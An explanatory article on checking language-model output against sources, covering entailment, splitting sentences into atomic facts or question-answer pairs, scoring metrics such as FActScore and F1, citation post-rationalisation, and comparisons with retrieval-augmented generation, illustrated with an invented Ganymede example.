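# Checking generated text part by part against sources, and whether retrieving documents is the better course

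## What it means for a source to support a sentence

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Trained on an enormous body of existing writing, it produces fluent sentences on almost any subject, with no sources attached. Some of those sentences are false, and they read just like the true ones. Grounding means tying each statement in a text to a document that supports it, so that a reader can check it. Software can try to do this after the text is written, by splitting sentences into parts and checking each part against sources. The main alternatives are to start with real documents and either show them to the reader or give them to the model before it writes.

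*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that hallucination has partly statistical causes. Some facts follow no pattern. A person's birthday can't be inferred from their name, for example, so a model that saw the date once in training has little basis for an answer. The paper derives a lower bound on such errors. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most benchmarks give no credit for that answer, while a guess sometimes earns credit. In May 2025, Kalai and his colleagues asked an open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

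### Entailment

A source supports a statement if a careful reader of the source would conclude that the statement is true. Language researchers call this relation *entailment*, the source the *premise*, and the statement the *hypothesis*. The relation runs one way: "Galileo discovered Ganymede in January 1610" entails "Galileo discovered Ganymede", but the shorter sentence does not entail the longer one.

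In 2005, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini made this a test for computer programs, the first in a series of challenges. The papers from that first challenge are in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment*. The early collections of examples were small. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues then released 570,152 sentence pairs, enough to train neural networks on the task, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015).

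Each of those pairs has one of the three classic labels, which the instructions to the people who wrote the pairs illustrate with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field". Given that caption, the sentence "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so it is *entailed*. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so it is *neutral*. "The pets are sitting on a couch" cannot be true of the same scene, so it is *contradicted*.

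This is looser than logical proof. The 2005 organisers assumed common background knowledge and accepted conclusions that were very probable. For example, one of their texts mentioned a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis was that the cardinal died in 1993. The pair counts as entailed even though he could in theory have died of his wounds in 1994.

People also disagree about whether a text supports a sentence. In *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007) discarded 19.2% of their pairs because annotators disagreed, generally when the hypothesis was more specific than the text. In the subset that Bowman and colleagues sent to extra annotators, all five chose the same label for only 58% of the pairs, though at least three agreed on 98%. So if a model matches human labels 85% of the time, the other 15% are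 probably not all model errors.

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a test for generated text. A passage P supports a sentence s if a reader would agree with the statement "According to P, s". For example, a passage that gives George Harrison's birth date and the release date of his first solo album supports the statement that he was 25 when it came out, even though the reader has to subtract one date from the other to get his age. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source, and therefore the truth of the sentence, to other measures.

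### One sentence, three parts

An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose a language model writes:

> Ganymede, discovered by Galileo in 1610, is the largest moon in the Solar System and has a thick atmosphere.

Suppose also that the source, likewise invented, is this:

> Galileo Galilei discovered Ganymede, a moon of Jupiter, in January 1610. It is the largest moon in the Solar System. Titan, the second largest, has a thick atmosphere.

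The source supports the claims about Ganymede's discovery and size, but not the claim about its atmosphere, because the thick atmosphere in the passage is Titan's. Although the real Ganymede has only a trace of oxygen around it, the atmosphere claim is neutral under the classic labels, because the passage does not establish what atmosphere Ganymede has. If the source also included a line such as "Ganymede has almost no atmosphere", the claim would be contradicted.

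The 2005 and 2007 challenges both required the text to entail all of the hypothesis, so one part that a reader could not infer made the answer no. Under that rule, a single yes or no on the whole Ganymede sentence has to be no, and a sentence with three made-up parts would get the same answer. An editor who sees only that answer cannot tell whether to cut five words or the whole sentence. A yes would be worse, because it would imply that the source supports the claim about the atmosphere.

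Sentences with only partial support are common in at least some text. In *WICE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared Wikipedia sentences with the web pages cited for them. In their development data, the cited pages fully supported 33.0% of the sentences, partially supported 54.7% and did not support 12.3%. Of the separate parts of these sentences, 55.8% had full support. The 54.7% is surely too high for Wikipedia as a whole, because Kamoi and colleagues kept only 16.3% of the sentences they started with. They filtered out, among others, sentences that did not split and sentences that an older model judged fully supported. They also dropped the classic labels, because "partially supported" and "not supported" sentences would usually both be labelled neutral, which is little use to someone verifying a fact.

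Judging each part of a sentence separately allows partial credit and shows where the error is. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* that it also makes the relevant passage easier to find.

### True, supported, derived

Talk of whether a sentence "has a source" often runs three properties together. A sentence is true if it fits the world. A given source supports it if the source entails it. The writer derived it from that source if that is where the statement actually came from. Any one of these can hold without the other two:

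| Statement and how it arose | True | Supported by the source | Derived from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ganymede has its own magnetic field", written from memory; the source is the passage above | Yes | No | No |
| "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street", written from memory; the source is the Holmes stories | No | Yes | No |
| "Ganymede has a thick atmosphere", written after mixing up the two moons in the passage above | No | No | Yes |

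The Holmes case comes from Wanner and colleagues, who use it to show that a checker compares a statement with a source, never with reality. An entailment model, the component that scores whether a passage supports a statement, fills in only the middle column.

An outdated source can support a sentence that is no longer true. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model with web search, whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal in August 2026. The model answered yes and cited an outdated article on PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. Checking the answer against the cited article would very likely have revealed no error. Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DREAM*, call the mistake of relying on such checks to establish truth the Citation-Alignment Fallacy, because a report can have entirely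 accurate citations and still be false or obsolete. When they put factual errors into research reports, the reports' scores on existing benchmarks hardly changed.

How much support tells a reader about truth depends on the setting. In the wider tests by Walters and colleagues, 27 of 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for up-to-date answers. Comparing answer and page would have caught most of those errors. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found no such link in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the cited statements in answers to health questions, and the share of supported statements in an answer had essentially no correlation (0.01) with its score on physician-written criteria. That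 comparison is crude, though, because it uses whole answers rather than single statements, and because most of the lost accuracy points were for missing content, which checking for support would not detect.

The opposite error is to treat a claim as false because no source supports it. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) lists this among its limitations. The study counted a claim as factual if a Wikipedia page entailed it, so a correct claim that the page omitted counted against the model. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, labelled every claim separately for where it came from and whether it was correct.

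Derivation is harder to observe than either. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, imagine a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and answers "Berlin" from its training text. If the model then cites a document that confirms the answer, the citation is correct, but the document did not help produce the answer. They call this post-rationalisation. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes *corroborative* attribution, which points to a source that supports a statement, from *contributive* attribution, which points to a source that helped produce it.

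To test for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues took short phrases from the answers of Command R+, a model trained to write answers with citations. They added each phrase to the end of another passage and ran the model again. It cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random and in 57% when it was a relevant passage that the model had previously left uncited. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model and counted only citations that moved for the same sentence. Their rates were lower, between 9.1% and 14.8% on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article on Ledger. After four words were added to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary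 instead.

The experiments show that a citation mark can follow matching words, which makes it poor evidence of where an answer came from. They do not quite prove that the model ignored the Ledger article, because the citation moved but the answer may still have come from the article. Finding out whether it did probably requires looking inside the model. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes an attempt to do this by altering internal components and recording the effect on citations. A reader who can open and judge a document needs only to know that the document supports the answer. Whether the answer came from the document matters more in fields like law and medicine, where documents are hard to judge and the citation itself becomes a reason to trust the answer.

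### Scoring a checker

A checker is the whole system that splits text, finds evidence, tests each part and combines the verdicts. Suppose one judges 100 parts of sentences, and people have already established that the sources support 80 of them. The counts here are invented:

| | Checker's verdict: supported | Checker's verdict: not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source supports the part | 70 | 10 | 80 |
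| Source does not support the part | 6 | 14 | 20 |

Plain accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, (70 + 14) / 100, or 84%. A checker that marked every part "supported" would score almost as well, at 80%. *Balanced accuracy* removes this advantage by averaging the success rates on supported and unsupported parts. The first checker gets 70 of 80 supported parts right (87.5%) and 14 of 20 unsupported ones (70%), so its balanced accuracy is about 79%. The checker that marks everything "supported" gets 100% and 0%, which averages to 50%.

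Someone who wants to catch unsupported statements will care about two other numbers. *Precision* is the share of the checker's alarms that are right: it raised 24 and 14 were right, so 58%. *Recall* is the share of the unsupported parts that it caught, 14 of 20, or 70%. A checker can buy recall by raising more alarms, usually at the price of precision. *F1* combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low if either one is low:

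F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.64

F1 can mislead because its value depends on which verdict it is calculated for. When it is calculated for "supported" instead of "not supported", the same checker scores 0.90, and one that always answers "supported" scores 0.89. *Macro F1*, the average of the F1 scores for both verdicts, separates them again, at 0.77 and 0.44. The same problem occurs in published results. On the Wikipedia parts in the study by Kamoi and colleagues, always answering "supported" gives an F1 of 71.6 and an accuracy of 55.8%. A model trained on the sentence pairs of Bowman and colleagues reached an F1 of only 73.3, although its accuracy was 11 points higher.

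### Three views of what to do

Advocates of checking parts argue that generated text is worth having if software tests each part of each sentence against a source and flags or corrects the parts that fail. Advocates of direct retrieval argue that real documents, or excerpts from them, serve readers better than generated text. Advocates of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) argue that the model should write only from passages that a search has already found, so that it has support for its text before it starts writing.

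Researchers have favoured RAG and related methods. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers and found that, among the methods that draw on outside documents, 58% retrieve before writing and 18% look for sources afterwards. These figures measure popularity, but the disagreement over which approach is better depends on questions that people can test. How often does an entailment model give the right verdict, and does splitting a sentence improve that verdict or add errors? What can still be wrong when every part passes? Do answers written from retrieved passages still contain unsupported statements? How much work does each approach require from the reader, who has to go through the documents, and from the operator, who has to run the checks?

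## The case for checking parts of sentences

Advocates of checking parts argue that too many sentences are only partly supported for it to make sense to judge each sentence as a whole. The best-known evidence comes from *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), in which people broke machine-written biographies into single pieces of information and compared each piece with Wikipedia. Sentences written by ChatGPT at the time contained 4.4 pieces on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces.

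The 40% figure describes one type of text from a long-outdated model. The nearest recent figures come from a different task. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 222 questions on four clinical guidelines and told them to attach an exact quotation to every claim. A language model then judged whether the quotations supported all, some or none of each sentence. The quotations supported only part of the sentence for 61% of Claude Opus 5's claims and 23% of GPT-5.4's, and the share ranged from 19% to 64% across the 14 models. Much of this partial support was due to poorly chosen quotations. When the researchers searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read for better ones, the share of its claims with full support rose from 37.1% to 85.1%. So how often sentences count as mixed depends heavily on how much of the source the judge is shown.

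*The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) audits Reddit Answers, a tool that writes answers from forum comments. It finds that the answers often put several propositions in one sentence, so it splits these sentences before checking them.

An alternative that takes less work is to keep checking whole sentences but add a middle label. TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, does this in its track for retrieval-augmented generation. In *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), human judges compared 6,742 sentences with the first passage each one cited. They labelled 25% of the sentences "partial support", which earns half a point. The following year's track still checks whole sentences (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*).

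Min and colleagues object that "partial" is a subjective label that judges may not agree on. The TREC results partly support this. GPT-4o, judging the same 6,742 pairs, chose the middle label for 36% of them and agreed with the human verdict on only 56%. The half point is also crude, because the Ganymede sentence, with two good parts out of three, would earn the same as a sentence with one good part out of ten.

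### What a smaller unit is good for

Checking a sentence in parts allows partial credit and locates the error. It also narrows the search for evidence. In Kamoi and colleagues' Wikipedia data, the cited pages contained about 120 sentences per claim. The evidence for a whole claim with at least some support took up 3.1 of those sentences on average, and the evidence for a single part took up 1.9. To check the discovery date in the Ganymede sentence, a reader needs only the first line of the passage.

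Advocates also expect checking parts of sentences to lead to better corrections. Min and colleagues tested this by asking ChatGPT to edit its own biographies using relevant Wikipedia passages, with and without a list of the facts in each sentence and human verdicts on them. With the list, its score for changing the right words rose from 43.9 to 63.5 out of 100, and its score for putting in the right new words rose from 16.8 to 28.3. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because the verdicts came from people, whereas a real checker's mistakes would carry over into the edits. The editor without the list also had no verdict, so part of the gain may have come from learning that something was wrong at all. Across the tests, the list cut the share of cases in which the editor copied the sentence or declared it free of errors from 37.3% to 3.9%. A fairer test would compare verdicts on parts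 with a verdict on the whole sentence.

Goyal and Durrett (2021) found that fine-grained human labels were more effective than sentence-level labels for training models to detect errors in summaries.

All this assumes that someone can say what a "part" is. Researchers have proposed several answers, which behave differently on the same sentence:

> Ganymede, discovered by Galileo in 1610, is the largest moon in the Solar System and has a thick atmosphere.

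The source, again, supports the discovery and the size, and gives the thick atmosphere to Titan.

### Grammatical links

The smallest unit, the dependency arc, comes from *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (Goyal and Durrett, 2020). A dependency parse represents a sentence as a set of links, or *arcs*. Each arc connects a word to another that depends on it and names the relation between them. In the Ganymede sentence, one arc connects "atmosphere" to its adjective "thick", another connects "has" to its object "atmosphere", and a third connects "has" to its subject "Ganymede". An arc counts as entailed if the source entails the relation the arc implies.

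The passage mentions a thick atmosphere and describes something that has one, so the first two arcs arguably pass. The subject arc fails because the passage says Titan has the atmosphere. The failed arc shows precisely that the model attached a real property to the wrong moon.

To score an arc, the program reads the source and the generated sentence together and turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the word's context. It joins the vectors for the arc's two words to a vector for the grammatical relation, and a small classifier converts the result into a probability that the source entails the arc. The score for the sentence is the average over its arcs:

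sentence score = (sum of the arc scores) / (number of arcs)

By the definition, a sentence should fail if any of its arcs fails. Goyal and Durrett tried using the lowest arc score instead of the average, but found it very unstable.

Training such a model requires labeled arcs, which few people can supply because annotators would have to understand the grammar labels and judge each link in isolation. Goyal and Durrett generated the training labels automatically. A paraphrasing model wrote ten versions of each of 20,000 sentences. Arcs that also appeared in the original or in a trusted paraphrase counted as entailed. New arcs in the three lowest-ranked versions counted as errors, but those that also appeared in the top-ranked version got no label. On 100 sentence pairs, the automatic labels agreed with hand labels 82% of the time.

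The resulting model picked the accurate summary in 83.6% of 373 pairs of news summaries, compared with 82.0% for a similar model that judged whole sentences and 83.9% for people. The lead over the whole-sentence model is slim, and Goyal and Durrett add that the whole-sentence model scored higher at one point in its training, though its results on ordinary entailment didn't show when to stop. The stronger argument for arcs is that they show where the error is.

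The weaknesses of arcs come from their small size. An arc does not mark "not" or "most", so the model has to pick these up from the rest of the sentence. The model was also less accurate on synonyms than on invented content or swapped subjects and objects. The method cannot detect omissions either. Given "In the morning, he goes jogging", it gives the fragment "In the morning" a high score.

### Subsets of the sentence's words

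Chen, Buthpitiya and colleagues (2022), in *PROPSEGMENT*, work with a larger unit, the *proposition*, which they define as a distinct fact that a reader learns directly from the sentence. They mark each proposition as a subset of the sentence's words, and the subsets can overlap. For the Ganymede sentence, a plausible marking is:

- **Ganymede, discovered by Galileo in 1610**, is the largest moon in the Solar System and has a thick atmosphere.
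- **Ganymede**, discovered by Galileo in 1610, **is the largest moon in the Solar System** and has a thick atmosphere.
- **Ganymede**, discovered by Galileo in 1610, is the largest moon in the Solar System and **has a thick atmosphere**.

The format can capture facts that have no verb of their own. One sentence in the collection says the Andy Warhol Museum "in his hometown, Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania" has a large collection of art. The source supports only the fact that Warhol came from Pittsburgh, which the sentence conveys without a separate clause. Tools that look for a verb and its subject tend to miss this fact.

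The collection contains more than 45,000 propositions from Wikipedia and news articles. Its two tasks are to find all the propositions in a sentence and to decide whether another document on the same topic entails each one. About 90% of the sentences that conveyed any information held more than one proposition. In 74% of the cases where another document supported anything in a sentence, it supported only part of the sentence. People wrote most of these sentences, and nobody claimed the other documents as their sources, so the 74% figure shows that partial support between texts is normal but is little help in estimating how often language models make things up.

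Finding the propositions was harder than judging whether a document supports them. Annotators reached an F1 of only 0.57 against each other, even when two markings needed just 80% overlap to count as a match. The best model scored 0.56 against the final markings, and human experts scored 0.67. In judging support, the best model reached a balanced accuracy of 89.8%, slightly above the experts' 88.3%.

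Because the propositions are made of the sentence's own words, a program can work out which words to highlight. It collects the words in the unsupported propositions and removes those that also appear in a supported one. For the Ganymede sentence, this leaves "has a thick atmosphere". Chen and colleagues tried the method on 2,500 machine-written news summaries and compared it with a model that accepted or rejected each summary whole. The two were about equally good at finding unsupported words, with F1 scores of 0.67 and 0.68. The benefit was in recognising supported words, where the score rose from 0.30 to 0.61.

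### Short sentences written by a language model

Most recent work asks a language model to rewrite the sentence as several short ones. Claim-Split, the method that Kamoi and colleagues used for their Wikipedia data, gives GPT-3.5 the instruction "Segment the following sentence into individual facts" and six worked examples. For the Ganymede sentence, a good answer would be:

- Galileo discovered Ganymede in 1610.
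- Ganymede is the largest moon in the Solar System.
- Ganymede has a thick atmosphere.

Each line is an ordinary sentence that anyone can read and any entailment model can take as input. But a program free to write new words can also write wrong ones or leave something out, so Kamoi and colleagues had people check the splits of 700 Wikipedia sentences. For 92.3% of the sentences, the parts covered everything in the original, and 97.7% of the parts stated their piece of it faithfully. Altogether, 8.6% of the sentences had an error. About a third of the errors were fairly trivial, such as ignoring a remark in brackets. A current model would probably do better than GPT-3.5, though the check does not measure that.

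The check also did not test whether the parts were as small as they could be, and many were not. Splitting had reduced the mixing of supported and unsupported content, but 18.2% of the parts in the development data still had only partial support.

### Atomic facts and the FActScore formula

Min and colleagues use the same kind of rewritten sentence, which they call an *atomic fact*: a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. They turned the verdicts on these facts into a score for a whole text and then for a model. If y is a text:

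f(y) = (atomic facts in y that the source supports) / (all atomic facts in y)

A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. The Ganymede sentence, split into the three parts above, scores 2/3, or 67%.

In the original study, three systems wrote biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, drafted the lists of atomic facts, and annotators revised them. Other annotators then checked each fact against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which could search the web, 71.5%.

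The formula measures precision, not recall, because it divides by the number of facts the model wrote. A model that wrote only "Galileo discovered Ganymede" would score 100%. Min and colleagues give the example of a short biography of Mary I of England that contains accurate facts but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Refusals don't lower the score either, and ChatGPT declined about 14% of the prompts. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of facts per answer next to the score.

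*FactCorrector* (2026) describes one way to add recall. An operator chooses K, the number of supported facts a good answer should contain, and recall is the number of supported facts in the answer divided by K, capped at 1. If K is 4, the Ganymede sentence has a recall of 2/4, and combining this with its precision of 2/3 gives an F1 of 0.57. This penalises short answers but does not measure whether the facts matter, so four trivial supported facts would still count as full recall.

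The score also depends on how finely someone splits the text. The worked examples that Min and colleagues gave InstructGPT often include a short fact and then a longer version of it. Split in that style, the Ganymede sentence might yield five facts:

- Galileo discovered Ganymede.
- Galileo discovered Ganymede in 1610.
- Ganymede is a moon.
- Ganymede is the largest moon in the Solar System.
- Ganymede has a thick atmosphere.

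The score is now 80%, although the sentence has not changed. This is a problem for anyone comparing published scores. When Wanner and colleagues split the same set of biographies with different prompts, Kamoi and colleagues' prompt produced an average of 20 valid parts per biography, and Min and colleagues' prompt produced about 32.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the formula: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these fit the assumptions reasonably well. Even there, about 70% of the annotator disagreements they examined were over facts whose support was debatable. The second assumption is probably the hardest to accept, since a wrong middle name counts as much as a false claim of a murder conviction.

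Facts can also depend on one another. For example, a biography might wrongly place an actor in a television series and then state the series' genre. The annotators labelled such follow-on facts "irrelevant", and the formula counts them as failures, so a single mistake can lead to several failures.

### Questions and answers

Cattan, Roit and colleagues, in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (2026), argue that atomic facts can be divided further. One of their examples is a news story about a man with measles whose cause of death was still unknown. A summary called him "a man who died of measles". A typical splitter produces the fact "The man died of measles", which is unsupported. The source supports the death but not the cause, and a single verdict on the whole fact does not show which part is unsupported.

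Their method, QASemConsistency, divides a sentence by *predicates* and *arguments*. A predicate is a word for an event or state, such as "died", and its arguments are the people, things, times and causes that go with it. A trained parser writes a question and answer for each pairing of a predicate with one argument. In the measles example, "Who died? A man" passes and "How someone died? From measles" fails. For the Ganymede sentence, the pairs would look roughly like this:

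- **discovered:** Who discovered something? Galileo. What did someone discover? Ganymede. When did someone discover something? In 1610.
- **is:** What is the largest moon in the Solar System? Ganymede.
- **has:** What has something? Ganymede. What does something have? A thick atmosphere.

Cattan and colleagues collected human judgments on 3,098 such pairs from news summaries, biographies and search engine answers. Each sentence produced 6.3 pairs on average, compared with 4.1 claims with Min and colleagues' method. For 27% of the predicates, the source supported some pairs but not others. This supports the argument for checking smaller units, but it does not prove that 27% of atomic facts are only partly supported. Splitting a sentence into atomic facts often separates a predicate's arguments already, as in "Galileo discovered Ganymede" and "Galileo discovered Ganymede in 1610".

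The better evidence is about human judgement. Agreement between annotators was between 0.67 and 0.79, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.35 in an earlier project that had people highlight unsupported words in summaries. Cattan and colleagues reused 74 of that project's summaries and found unsupported pairs in ten that the earlier annotators had passed as fully supported. On inspection, seven of the ten contained errors, two were open to interpretation and one was a false alarm. In one of the seven, the United States was withdrawing from talks "to try to broker" a ceasefire, whereas in the source the talks were to sustain one.

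They also asked people which of two summaries was more faithful to its source. The share of supported pairs had a correlation of 0.73 with these preferences over 37 comparisons, against 0.11 for the highlighted words. On biographies, the correlation was 0.71, against 0.67 for FActScore, but 16 comparisons are too few to show a real difference. There is no good evidence yet that scoring by the finer unit ranks texts better than scoring by atomic facts.

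Checking small units separately can miss an error, as the Ganymede sentence shows. The error is in the combination of "Ganymede" and "a thick atmosphere", and the last two pairs separate them. The source supports "What does something have? A thick atmosphere", because Titan has one. Whether it supports "What has something? Ganymede" depends on what "something" means. Human annotators see the whole sentence and can work that out. The trained entailment models that Cattan and colleagues tested received only the source, the question and the answer, so they could in principle mark both pairs as supported and miss the error.

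The method does not always divide sentences finely enough either. It has no separate pair for an adjective, so if the text said Ganymede had a thick atmosphere and the source said it was thin, "atmosphere" would fail along with "thick". The method also ignores the order of events. Cattan and colleagues point out that it would treat "John missed the train and arrived late" and "John arrived late and missed the train" as the same.

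### Choosing between the units

| Unit | Works with an ordinary entailment model? | Where the Ganymede error shows up | Context at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical link | No, needs its own model | The link from "has" to "Ganymede" | Negation and quantity |
| Subset of words | Not directly, as many subsets are not sentences | "has a thick atmosphere", after subtraction | Names and references given elsewhere in the text |
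| Short rewritten sentence | Yes | "Ganymede has a thick atmosphere" | Time, cause and other ties between parts |
| Question and answer | Yes, joined into one text | "What has something? Ganymede", if the checker knows what "something" is | The other arguments of the same predicate |

An ordinary entailment model takes two pieces of readable text as input, which favours the last two rows. Question-and-answer pairs work surprisingly well. When Cattan and colleagues turned the pairs into plain statements, the balanced accuracy of a mid-sized open model fell by 3.3 to 6.3 points. They suspect that question words such as "where" and "why" help by indicating what kind of relation to look for.

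The best unit for locating errors depends on the error and on who has to fix it. Grammatical links and question-and-answer pairs most precisely identify a wrong cause or subject. For an editor deciding what to cut, the subset of words is better because it gives a phrase to delete. The short sentence is precise enough for most purposes, because a reader told that "Ganymede has a thick atmosphere" is unsupported does not need to know which grammatical link failed.

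Short sentences lose context, however. In their annotation guidelines, Min and colleagues warn about a sentence that says Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry while she was at the Sorbonne. One of its parts is "Marie Curie was in Sorbonne University". A source could support that part even if she was there only in other years, and the annotators had to look back at the full sentence to judge it correctly. An entailment model that receives only the part lacks this context, so the splitter has to include it in the part.

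## How a checker works, from splitting to verdict

A typical checker selects the statements worth checking, splits them into parts, adds any context a part needs to make sense alone, finds evidence for each part, scores the part against that evidence, combines the scores and acts on any failure. Some systems merge or skip steps, but a mistake at one step usually carries through to the end.

To follow the steps, suppose that the Ganymede sentence comes after another one:

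> Jupiter's moons are endlessly fascinating. Ganymede, discovered by Galileo in 1610, is the largest moon in the Solar System and has a thick atmosphere.

### Selecting what to check

No source can establish that Jupiter's moons are endlessly fascinating. A checker that tested this sentence would probably mark it unsupported and unfairly lower the text's score. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found this problem in earlier methods that extract everything. One of them, SAFE, produced "claims" such as "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better".

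VeriScore prompts a language model to extract only verifiable claims. Each claim should describe a single event or state, with any details of time or place needed to identify it. "Galileo discovered Ganymede in 1610" describes an event, and "Ganymede is the largest moon in the Solar System" describes a state. Three people compared VeriScore's claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. VeriScore found about two claims per sentence in machine-written biographies and 0.03 per sentence in short stories.

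Some sentences mix fact and opinion. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a system, Claimify, that cuts such sentences down to their verifiable content. It should reduce "Ganymede, the loveliest of moons, is larger than Mercury" to "Ganymede is larger than Mercury".

Selecting too few claims is worse than selecting too many. An extra claim may cause a false alarm, which a reader can dismiss, but a discarded claim never reaches the entailment model, so the checker can't flag an error in it. Song and colleagues report that SAFE's filter for irrelevant claims also removed verifiable ones.

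### Splitting without changing the meaning

Metropolitansky and Larson set three criteria for the extracted claims. If the original text is true, every claim must be true. Together, the claims must cover everything verifiable in the text. Each claim must also keep its original meaning when it stands alone, which is the aim of decontextualisation. They do not require claims to be as small as possible, because there is no obvious place to stop dividing them. For example, "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be divided until one of the claims is "California exists".

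Claimify looks for ambiguity before it splits a sentence. In "They will update the policy next year", a reader may not know who "they" are, which policy it is or which year is meant. Grammar can also be ambiguous. If AI "has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", each company may have done both things or only one. The language model judges whether readers who saw the surrounding text would probably agree on one meaning. If so, it rewrites the sentence to make that meaning explicit; otherwise, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. This avoids checking a claim the text may not have made, but a careful operator would tell the reader that the sentence was not checked.

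Claimify also puts inferred context in square brackets, as in "Ganymede [a moon of Jupiter] has a thick atmosphere", so a reviewer can see which words the checker added.

It is hard to decide how much context to add to each claim. If a claim has too little, a document about something else can seem to support it. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence that calls Stephen Miller "the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies". If the splitter shortens this to "Miller has been described as an architect", a search may return a document about a John Miller who designs buildings, and the checker will accept the claim based on evidence about the wrong man.

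Too much context undoes the splitting. Suppose the atmosphere claim becomes "Ganymede, the moon of Jupiter that Galileo discovered in 1610, has a thick atmosphere". When this fails, the verdict no longer shows whether the atmosphere or the date was the problem. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, propose a rule for finding the middle ground. Of all the wordings that make a claim unambiguous, the splitter should choose the one that the most documents would support:

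best wording = the m in M with the largest |E(m)|

Here M is the set of unambiguous wordings, and |E(m)| is the number of documents that fully support wording m. Nobody can count those documents, so the method approximates the rule with two prompts. The first prompt has a language model judge whether several people or things share the subject's name and, if so, what kind of detail would tell them apart, such as a profession or birth year. The second prompt adds that detail.

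They measured the harm from both too much and too little context. To test for too much, they had a model write articles that supported every fact in a text except one, and looked for claims that failed because the splitter had added the missing fact to them. For example, the splitter turned "The album was released in 2018" into a claim about a "compilation album". An article that gave the date but did not call the album a compilation could not support that claim. Needless additions like this caused failures in 1.7% of claims with a careful prompt and 9.6% with a looser one. At the higher rate, a biography with dozens of facts would contain several such errors.

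To test the effect of missing context, Gunjal and Durrett used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. With bare atomic facts, the checker reached the right verdict on the right person's page 68.7% of the time. Rewriting the facts to add context raised this to between 73.4% and 76.2%, depending on the prompts. The looser prompt scored highest, and the two-prompt method reached 74.7%. However, when they inspected 25 claims by hand, they judged 52% of the two-prompt rewrites both clear and minimal, compared with 16% for the looser prompt. Twenty-five claims are too few to settle which method is best, but the accuracy results show that adding some context helps.

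Some claims need many words to make them self-contained. Kamoi and colleagues mention a sentence about "the fresco" that would need a long description to identify the fresco. They suggest keeping the part short and giving the checker the original text too.

### Finding the evidence

If the text is a summary, the source is already known and the checker only has to find the relevant lines in it. Otherwise it has to search for evidence. VeriScore enters each claim into Google Search and keeps the titles and snippets of up to ten results. Human judges found that 35.6% of first results helped settle the claim, compared with 13.3% of last results.

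Searching for the claim itself can return pages that repeat its mistake. *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a sentence saying that California produces the most peaches. Searching for that sentence returned an article with the same claim, while searching for "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article reporting that South Carolina had overtaken California. For the same reason, "What is Ganymede's atmosphere like?" is a better query than "Ganymede has a thick atmosphere".

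Many search systems compare *embeddings*, vectors that are similar for texts with similar meanings. An ordinary sentence encoder gives the whole Ganymede sentence one vector, which blends the discovery, the size and the atmosphere. *Sub-Sentence Encoder* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an encoder that gives each proposition its own vector. It processes the full sentence and produces a vector for every word. For the atmosphere proposition, it averages only the vectors for "Ganymede" and "has a thick atmosphere" and passes the result through a small neural network. Because the encoder has processed the whole sentence, the proposition's vector can still reflect the context, which may reduce the need to rewrite the proposition.

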